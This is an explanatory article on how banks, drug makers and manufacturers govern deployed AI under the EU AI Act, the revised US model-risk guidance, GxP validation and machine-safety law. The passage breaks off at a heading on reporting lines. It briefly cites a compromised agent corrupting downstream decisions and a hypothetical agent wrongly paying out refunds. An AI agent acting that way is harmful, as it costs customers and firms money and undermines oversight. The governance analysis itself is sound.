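# How banks, drug makers and manufacturers govern the AI they deploy

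## What a company that deploys AI has to govern

AI governance in a company that uses AI means deciding which AI systems to use, for which purposes and under what controls. Most of these companies buy AI, receive it as a feature of software they already have, or build smaller systems from bought parts, and do not develop advanced AI themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British financial regulators, 75 per cent of responding firms already used AI, and about a third of the reported uses involved third-party implementation (cited in Okoro and Radeljić, 2026, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*).

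A hypothetical company makes domestic gas boilers in the European Union and lends households the money to buy them. A chatbot from a software vendor answers customers' questions. A scoring model from a credit bureau estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. Cameras on the production line detect scratched or dented casings, using a model that the company's engineers trained on their own photographs. An update to the office software added a feature that drafts emails and summarises meetings. The company also runs an agent, an AI system that takes actions rather than only returning answers. It reads warranty claims, orders spare parts and starts refunds.

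The company decides what each of these systems is for, which data go into it, who may use it and what it may access. For example, the company can give the agent access to the parts catalogue and a refund limit of €200, but no access to payroll. It also decides when a person has to check an output before it takes effect. It can switch a system off too, but this is practical only while somebody still knows how to handle a warranty claim without the agent.

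The boiler maker has little control over how most of its AI is trained. Its chatbot, office assistant and agent run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that developers frequently adapt to particular domains. The company did not choose the training data for these models and usually cannot inspect it. It also does not decide when the models change. If the vendor replaces the model behind the chatbot in June, the company's March tests were run on a system that its customers no longer use. The inspection cameras are the only system whose training and updates the company also controls.

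### Deployers, providers and the three lines

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines the two main roles. The current definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The boiler maker is a deployer of all five systems. It is also the provider of the inspection model, because the definition of a provider includes putting a system into service for one's own use.

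Companies govern use cases more than software. A use case is one AI system used for one purpose in one business process. If a company uses the same AI office assistant to summarise the weekly sales meeting and to rank job applicants, it has two use cases under one licence, with very different consequences for the people involved.

The AI governance function is the people, committees and procedures by which the company makes these decisions. Many companies fit it into the older three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, revised in 2020. The first line is the business unit that takes a risk and is responsible for managing it. The second line is a separate function, such as risk or compliance, that sets rules and challenges the business unit. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks whether the arrangement works and reports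 to the governing body. At the boiler maker, the head of lending answers for the credit model, a risk officer with no lending target can object to it, and an auditor later checks how the objection was handled.

The EU's code of practice for developers of foundation models divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that those developers must allocate: risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. The code does not bind the boiler maker, but because the two divisions are similar, a company can more easily ask a vendor who holds each responsibility.

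### The harms at stake

Customers can lose money or be wrongly refused a loan. A chatbot that gives bad advice about a smell of gas can get someone killed. At drug companies, patients are also at risk, for instance when a system that sorts reports of side effects misses a serious one. Other systems rank, schedule or monitor workers and job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether the decision was unfair to someone, such as a job applicant.

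The firm itself can face fines, compensation claims, leaks of trade secrets that staff paste into an outside tool, a stopped production line, and refunds to fraudsters who have learned how to phrase a claim. The size of these losses is a poor guide to the harm done to other people. A wrongly refused loan costs the boiler maker a small margin, while the applicant may go through a winter without heating. A governance function that considers only the company's losses will therefore rank its use cases wrongly.

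Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A deployer deals mostly with malfunctions, and with malicious use where outsiders can feed text to its systems. One company's controls can do little about systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes good practice a legal duty for some of these harms. It covers deployers in the Union, and providers and deployers elsewhere when people in the Union use the system's output. Okoro and Radeljić give the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score generated in Nairobi.

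Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and sorting CVs. Annex I lists product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under that annex if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The boiler maker's credit model is high-risk under Annex III. Its cameras are not high-risk, because the amended Act excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of quality control. If the cameras checked gas-tight welds, the exclusion would not apply, because it does not cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The company would then have to work out whether a camera in the factory counts as a component of the boiler.

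The chatbot, the office assistant and the refund agent fall outside the high-risk class as the company now uses them, but agents can move into it. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) as covering agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that collected an applicant's payslips, requested the score and sent the refusal would be an obvious candidate. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form.

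**Article 26** contains the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which carries the full text, the deployer must:

- use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
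- monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or assists in making them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules meet the monitoring duty by complying with those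 rules.

The oversight duty requires authority, so a loan officer who sees the score but is not allowed to override it, even if well trained, hardly satisfies the article.

**Article 27** also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess the creditworthiness of individuals, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The boiler maker therefore needs an assessment for its credit model. It would not need one for a CV-sorting tool, because it is a private employer, but the Article 26 duties would still apply. The assessment describes the process in which the company will use the system, how long and how often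 it will use it, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what happens if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer notifies the authority of the results. Since the 2026 amendments, it can refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider and take on that role's much heavier duties, including technical documentation and conformity assessment. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system so that it remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department could make the last of these changes in an afternoon, without buying anything, by configuring the general office assistant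 to rank applicants.

The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a vendor's terms can therefore leave the personnel department with a provider's obligations but none of the documents it needs to meet them. A manufacturer can also be a provider from the start. If the boiler maker sold a boiler under its own name with a high-risk AI safety component inside, it would be the provider of that component.

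### The dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 26. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies missing deadlines for technical standards in April and August 2025.

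| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; the duty to support staff's AI literacy, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the Article 50 transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
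| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III, including Articles 25, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I, including Articles 25 and 26 |

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for deployers' duties. Some work from 2026 still uses superseded dates. For example, Okoro and Radeljić treat important high-risk requirements as applicable since August 2026 and the product-related ones as applicable from August 2027.

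The boiler maker therefore has a year, and possibly longer, before the Act's duties apply to its credit model. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The credit bureau decides when to redesign its model, so its release schedule may determine when the boiler maker's duties begin. A company that tracks vendor updates only as a technical matter could miss that date.

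Some duties already apply regardless of an AI system's risk class. The European Union now requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee any particular level. The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the law firm Garrigues confirms. They require chatbot providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

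### Two voluntary frameworks

The AI Act covers only a minority of a typical company's use cases in detail, and many companies base their governance of the rest on one of two voluntary documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework describes characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness, and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture. "Map" covers establishing a system's context and whom it may affect, "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "Manage" covers deciding what to do about them, including whether to stop. NIST lists outcomes that an organisation should reach under each function, but sets no thresholds, such as how accurate a lender's credit model has to be.

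ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation directs its development or use of AI. It has the same structure as the ISO standards for quality and information security, with sections on leadership, planning, resources, operation, evaluation and improvement. A company that adopts it must assess AI risks and the effects of its systems on individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and information for users, and the company must justify leaving any out. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard allows outside auditors to certify companies.

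An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the organisation rather than its products. The auditor examines procedures, records and a sample of how people follow them, within a scope that the company proposed. Testing a credit model, by contrast, means running it on a set of applications and measuring how often it is wrong, and for whom. Whether or not certification changes practice overall, a company can hold a valid certificate and run a poor model, so a buyer who receives a vendor's certificate still needs test results for the system it intends to use.

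Under EU law, providers whose high-risk AI systems conform to harmonised European standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements, once the EU has published the standards' references in its Official Journal. Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give providers that presumption. European Parliament Research reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026 and that the others are still in development.

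### The sequence of tasks

Okoro and Radeljić propose seven steps for companies outside the EU: map their exposure to EU law, inventory their AI systems, classify roles and risks, establish governance, strengthen contracts, keep evidence, and monitor. They put the inventory early because they think much compliance guidance wrongly assumes that a company already knows which AI systems it has. But someone has to be responsible for compiling the inventory, so a company usually needs at least a provisional governance function first.

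The boiler maker's refund agent illustrates the order of the work. The company first names an owner, here the head of customer service, and decides who may overrule that person. The owner enters the use case in the inventory, the company's record of its AI uses, with its purpose, its vendor, the data it reads and the actions it can take. The governance function then assigns a risk tier, which determines how much review the agent gets. The tier is higher because the agent can pay out money. Reviewers test the agent on old warranty claims, including fraudulent ones, while the purchasing department checks the vendor and negotiates notice of model changes. Approval comes with conditions, such as the €200 limit, above which a person must sign. Once the agent is live, the owner watches error rates and complaints, and brings the use case back for review when the vendor changes the model or customer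 service wants to raise the limit. The board receives a summary of the company's high-tier uses, the incidents, and the risks management has chosen to accept. Banks, drug makers and manufacturers do this work on top of sector rules that are often much older than the AI Act.

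## What banks, drug makers and manufacturers already had in place

Long before they bought AI, banks, drug makers and manufacturers had methods for deciding whether a technical system was fit to use. Banks validate the models behind their financial decisions, drug makers validate the computer systems that affect medicines, and manufacturers assess the hazards of machines. These methods work reasonably well for AI that produces a number or a label and stays the same once installed, but poorly for language models and agents.

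### Model risk management in banks

American banks built their model controls around the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, issued it that April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a contributed article in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on risk models that underestimated how far losses would coincide, and too few people inside the banks had challenged the models.

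The two agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. They thought a model could cause harm if it was wrong, or if it was sound but a bank used it for something its developers did not intend, such as scoring small firms with a model built on mortgage data.

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a mortgage applicant is to default. The developers document its purpose, data and method, and test it, including under unusual market conditions. The lending unit becomes the model's owner, and the bank adds it to a firm-wide inventory. The bank then has the model validated by people who did not build it, will not use it and have no stake in its approval.

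The validators first assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the variables make sense, whether the data resemble the bank's own borrowers, and how much the estimate moves when an input changes slightly. Once the model is live, they or others monitor whether the input data are still accurate and whether anyone has changed the code without approval. They also study overrides, because the model probably needs rebuilding if loan officers often overrule it and turn out to be right.

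The last part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with what happened. Say the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, so it forecasts 200 defaults. If the model were right and defaults were independent, the actual number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95 years out of 100. If 320 borrowers defaulted, the validators would look for a cause. But defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the validators must decide how much to widen the acceptable range. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that this kind of back-testing is not mechanical and told banks to document their choices.

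A validator who finds significant deficiencies in a model can stop the bank from using it, or allow only tightly limited use until the developers have fixed it. After approval, the bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates any material change. Internal audit checks whether the validators did this work properly and on time, but does not repeat it.

The 2011 guidance calls the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the incentive to challenge a model, and one who has never worked with machine learning may lack the competence. Influence is harder to see from an organisation chart, and the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because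 of a validation. If a bank's validators have approved 300 models and changed none, either the developers are exceptionally good or the validators are weak. The same test is useful for any AI governance function.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it covers fewer systems and gives banks more discretion.

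The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method and have dropped the word "mathematical" from the definition. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A filter that holds every transfer above $10,000 to a new payee is therefore no longer a model, but a system that estimates the probability of fraud still is. In 2011 the regulators had described spreadsheets and other user-built tools as particularly prone to model risk.

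The agencies expect the revised guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many models or complex ones, or do business that community banks usually do not. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no threshold in their 2011 guidance, and the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted that guidance in 2017, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

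Within a bank, the amount of control now depends more explicitly on a model's materiality, which the bank judges from the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the output matters to business decisions. A model that sets the bank's capital is material on both counts. For a model it judges immaterial, the bank may do no more than identify it, monitor its performance and check whether it has become material. Reviews no longer follow a yearly or other fixed schedule.

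The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. The law firm Orrick reads this as giving less weight to the validators' independence (*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The change is smaller than it looks, since the 2011 guidance already described independence as a means rather than an end. But an examiner or auditor can check in an hour whether validators report to the head of lending, while judging the rigour of their review takes much longer and requires expertise.

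In 2011 model risk meant the potential for adverse consequences from wrong or misused outputs, including damage to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve now defines it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Neither definition was written with refused applicants in mind, and a bank that closely follows the new one has even less reason to consider them. Fair-lending law still protects those applicants, so the bank needs a separate check for them.

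The revised guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model therefore can no longer object simply because the bank departed from the guidance, and has to show that the gap is unsafe or breaks a law. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but its repeated references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it.

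### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI is still covered. For machine-learning models that have no theory to examine, the agencies suggest that validators may find it more practical to measure how the model reaches its results or to compare it with other models.

The same footnote leaves the controls for excluded systems to each bank's own risk management, so the bank must still control them, but without model-specific guidance. The boundary is also awkward when an excluded system supplies inputs to a covered model. For example, a language model might read applicants' payslips and pass an income figure to the default model. Only the default model is in scope, but the new guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk, so anyone who validates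 the default model properly will have to find out how often the language model misreads a payslip.

There were reasons for treating these systems separately. A language model computes a summary of a customer's complaint from probabilities, but the summary is hard to describe as a quantitative estimate. In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a contributor argues that such tools are nearly impossible to validate before deployment, because vendors update them continuously, their inputs shift and users keep finding new purposes for them.

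A bank can test a language model when its use is narrow. If the model only reads payslips, for example, the bank can run it on 2,000 old ones, count the errors, and repeat the test after each vendor update. It cannot test everything that customers might type into an open chatbot. With an agent, the bank also has to test sequences of actions, because steps that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together.

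### The argument over loosening

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, made the industry's case in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office. It wrote that banks did not know which AI systems counted as models, which could lead them to delay or avoid even low-risk tools. It considered independent review increasingly burdensome as the number of models grew, and unnecessary for the lowest-risk ones. It also said that large AI vendors often would not provide the information that examiners expected banks to have, while nonbank lenders typically faced scrutiny only when they broke the law.

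The association called SR 11-7 an effective foundation and asked for clarifications rather than an overhaul. It also wanted the same principles to apply to non-banks. The agencies went further, excluding whole classes of AI and disclaiming supervisory criticism. The letter's discussion of model risk contains no figures for delayed projects or the cost of reviews, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was. Some regulators shared the association's general view. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 for lighter oversight of low-risk AI, as reported by Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*.

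The second American Banker contributor adds that refusing to use a model can also be dangerous. Attackers do not wait for banks to validate their models, and a bank that cannot deploy AI to find holes in its own software may be less safe as a result. This is a good argument for speed but a weaker one against SR 11-7, because that 2011 guidance already let banks use a model before full validation when they could not feasibly complete it, provided they told users and senior management and added other controls.

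Critics object mainly to the gap that the agencies left. The first American Banker contributor accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative systems, and the bank will have to work out its own answer. The contributor worries most about chains of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input and errors spread, and says that SR 11-7 governed individual models, each with a named owner.

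The older guidance covered more than that suggests. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to assess the combined risk from their models, including interactions between them, and to test how one model's results affect other models that use them. The revised guidance still addresses interactions, but only for the models it covers. The article also cites the company Galileo AI's finding that one compromised agent corrupted 87 per cent of downstream decisions within four hours. The article does not describe the systems involved, so the figure is weak evidence about banks.

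State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that left agentic AI outside their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

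### What examiners ask

The exclusion did not stop examiners from asking about generative AI. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to three anonymous sources in a Reuters report, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. One of the sources said that AI came up in every examination. The examiners wanted to know:

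- where the bank uses AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening;
- whether a tool can reach data beyond its authorised limits, or infer them by combining what it can see;
- how people oversee the system, whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut it down, and who has the authority to use it;
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards for governance and security;
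- what the bank will do if a system fails, and whether it can leave a vendor after a safety breach.

Hardly any of the examiners' questions are about validation in the sense of SR 11-7. They concern access, authority and dependence on others, which matter more for an agent than its average accuracy does. The examiners were gathering information and did not yet prescribe answers. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported further questions from three top US regulators, including whether banks deploy Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defence and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

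Formal consultation has moved more slowly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that announced the new guidance, said a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, would come "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It is unclear whether the agencies have published it since. But examiners now have the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November framework for evaluating banks' use of AI.

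### Validated systems in drug companies

A drug maker cannot test every vial of an injectable medicine for sterility, because the test destroys the vial. It has to show instead that its process reliably produces good vials, and keep records that let an inspector reconstruct what happened to each batch. The "good practice" (GxP) rules for making, testing and trialling medicines extend this reasoning to computers. If software controls a filling line or stores trial results, the company has to prove that the software works as intended and that nobody can change the records unnoticed.

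The procedure, computer-system validation, begins with written user requirements. For a camera system on a filling line, one requirement might be to reject every vial containing less than 10 millilitres. The company assesses the supplier, works out which failures could hurt a patient, and writes tests that trace back to each requirement. Installation qualification then confirms that the right version of the software is on the right equipment. Operational qualification checks each function against its specification, including just below and above the limit, with vials of 9.9 and 10.1 millilitres. Performance qualification shows that the system works in the real process, with the company's own operators and products.

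The people who run the process and the system usually do much of the testing. The quality unit, which is responsible for product quality and has no production target, approves the result. After release, the system is under change control, which means nobody installs an update until the company has assessed its effect and decided which tests to repeat. The company also reviews the system periodically to find any changes missed by this process.

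Companies can put a trained model through most of this process, but they have to rethink the tests. Conventional software that fails to reject the 9.9 millilitre vial has a fault. An image-recognition model will reject most such vials and miss a few, so the company has to decide in advance how many misses it can accept and test enough vials to measure the rate. Language models are harder to validate because the same question can produce different answers, the possible questions are endless, and change control doesn't work if a vendor updates its model without notice.

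In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. It covers AI whose output bears on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used for drug discovery or internal efficiency, such as help with drafting a submission. The FDA proposed seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, then the model's context of use, which means what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. It then assesses the model's risk, plans how to establish that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that context.

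The risk assessment combines model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that a wrong decision could do. In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which stay under observation in hospital. Both influence and consequence are high. In another, a camera system measures the fill of vials. A wrong volume could harm a patient, but the company also tests a sample from each batch before release, so the model has less influence and the FDA put the risk at medium.

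Under this method, a company whose model is not good enough can improve it, test it harder, reduce its influence by adding other evidence, add controls, or abandon it. The method assesses a model for its context of use, so it does not exclude generative models by type. However, an open-ended assistant is hard to assess because nobody can state its context of use precisely.

The European Commission proposed stricter rules for drug factories in July 2025, when it published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It took comments until 7 October. The draft covers AI models in critical applications, those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, which do not keep learning during use, and only deterministic ones, which give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, companies should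 not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them elsewhere in manufacturing if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that each output is suitable.

For the models it allows, the draft makes validation a matter of statistical testing. The company describes the expected inputs, including rare ones, and sets acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A drug maker that replaces human inspectors therefore has to know how many bad vials they missed, which many factories may never have measured. The test data must be independent of the training data, and the company must control who can see them. The system should log its confidence in each result and mark doubtful results as undecided. Once the model is in use, the company monitors whether inputs drift away from the data it tested.

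Both documents were published as drafts, so a drug maker should look for final versions before relying on their wording. They also leave much of a drug company's AI to other controls. For example, an assistant that drafts a report on a production fault may count as non-critical, even though the fault will come back if the reviewer accepts a plausible but wrong cause.

### Machines, factory networks and works councils

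Manufacturers have long treated new equipment as a source of injury. Under the international standard ISO 12100, an engineer lists a machine's hazards and estimates how severe and likely the injuries are. The engineer then reduces the risk in a fixed order, first by designing the hazard away, then by adding guards and protective devices, and last by providing warnings and instructions. For a welding robot at the boiler maker, that could mean limiting its force and reach, then fencing it and fitting a light curtain that stops the arm when someone steps through.

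The light curtain performs a safety function, and engineers express the reliability it needs as a number. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines five performance levels. At the second highest, the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour, or less than one failure in about 114 years of continuous running. Engineers can calculate this for switches and relays because these parts wear out at known rates.

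No similar calculation exists for a camera model designed to recognise people. Testing might show that it misses a person in one image out of 10,000, but those misses will not be random. They may cluster on people who are crouching or wearing dark overalls in poor light, and if the model misses a worker in one image, it will probably miss them in the next hundred. Many factories therefore let AI steer or optimise a machine but rely on a conventional device, which the AI cannot override, to stop it.

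The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, brings machine learning into machine safety law from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but an outside body will have to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. These machines must also stay within their defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether it covers models that learned from data but no longer change after installation, as is the case for most models on factory floors.

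These duties fall mainly on the company that makes the machine, but a deployer takes them on if it substantially modifies the machine. The regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. If the boiler maker's engineers add a vision model that lets the welding robot run faster near people, and the cell then needs new protective devices tied into its safety controls, the boiler maker legally becomes the manufacturer of the part it changed, or of the whole machine if the change affects its overall safety.

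Connecting AI to a factory also exposes the factory to attack. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. The principles are meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but ordinary manufacturers run much of the same equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge, with a safe fallback if the AI fails. They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. They also consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions.

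In German manufacturing, the workforce also has some control. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, before it introduces technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The Federal Labour Court has interpreted this to cover any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. If the boiler maker's plant is in Germany and its inspection cameras record the time of each scratch, managers can work out which shift caused it, so the company needs the works council's agreement to use the cameras. Since 2021 the Act has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the council does not have to convince the employer that it needs one.

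The right to co-determination has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from allowing staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data those accounts recorded. The right would apply to a company licence with usage logs. Co-determination therefore covers office assistants, which machine safety rules do not, but only for what they reveal about employees. Neither the works council nor the safety engineer is responsible for checking whether an assistant summarises a maintenance manual correctly.

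### The three traditions compared

| | Unit controlled | Who validates | What triggers re-validation | Main gap for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks (US) | The quantitative model | Experts with enough independence from the developers to stay objective | Material changes, new uses and poor results; the yearly review ended in April 2026 | The guidance excludes it, so each bank designs its own controls |
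| Drug makers | The computer system in its intended use | Process and system owners test; the quality unit approves | Any change that could affect the validated state; problems found in periodic review | Tests assume repeatable outputs and a fixed version; draft Annex 22 keeps it out of critical manufacturing uses |
| Manufacturers | The machine and its safety functions | The machine's maker, with an outside body for some machine-learning safety components | A substantial modification or a new hazard | Its errors have no calculable failure rate, and office uses fall outside machine safety |

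## Assigning responsibility and staffing the function

Banks have model validators, drug makers have quality units and manufacturers have safety engineers, but none of them is automatically responsible for an AI office assistant or refund agent. A company has to decide who is accountable for each use of AI, which executive the AI governance function reports to, how much of the work a central team does, and what a committee may forbid. Many companies never decide which executive the function reports to, so it stays with whichever department first raised the subject.

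### Who is accountable

At the boiler maker, the head of customer service is accountable for the refund agent. She requested it, pays for it from her budget, and can have her staff go back to handling claims by hand. The head of the AI governance function is accountable for the rules and the quality of the review. If he were also accountable for the agent, managers would treat his approval as transferring the risk to him, and he would be reviewing his own decisions.

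The drawback is that a business owner wants the system to succeed. The head of customer service may have a target for fast refunds, and she may not understand how the agent fails. The agent also uses things she doesn't control: the finance department's payment system, access rights set by the IT department, and a model that the vendor can change. Suppose it wrongly pays 400 customers €180 each over a weekend. Three departments and a supplier each had a part in the €72,000 loss. The agent will probably run until Monday unless the company has already agreed who may stop it on a Saturday.

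Many companies seem not to have agreed on how they would halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs, and 56 per cent did not know how quickly their company could do so. Some may have had no reason to know, so the figure probably overstates the problem.

A shared tool needs an owner in IT and one in each department that uses it. The boiler maker has one licence for its office assistant but dozens of uses for it. Someone in IT has to be responsible for the settings and updates, and a manager in each department has to be responsible for what the staff there do with it. It also helps to assign ownership to a post rather than a person, so that a use case doesn't lose its owner whenever somebody changes jobs.

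The law already holds some individuals in finance and pharma to account. When a bank breaks the rules, British regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for the area involved if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In the EU, a "qualified person" has to certify each batch of a medicine before release. These people remain responsible when AI does part of the work. The law creates no equivalent role for a boiler maker's chatbot, so the company has to create one itself.

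It is less clear how senior the head of the function should be. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains the best available survey, though both its publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, sells training and certificates in AI governance, and Credo AI sells software for it. The IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. The most senior person working on AI governance was a senior vice president in 19 per cent of the organisations, a director in another 19 per cent and a vice president in 18 per cent. Only 11 per cent had someone from the top executive team in that position, and these tended to be organisations just starting out. In a small company the finance chief may get the job because nobody else can do it, so a senior title is weak evidence of how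 much time the job gets.

### Where the function reports

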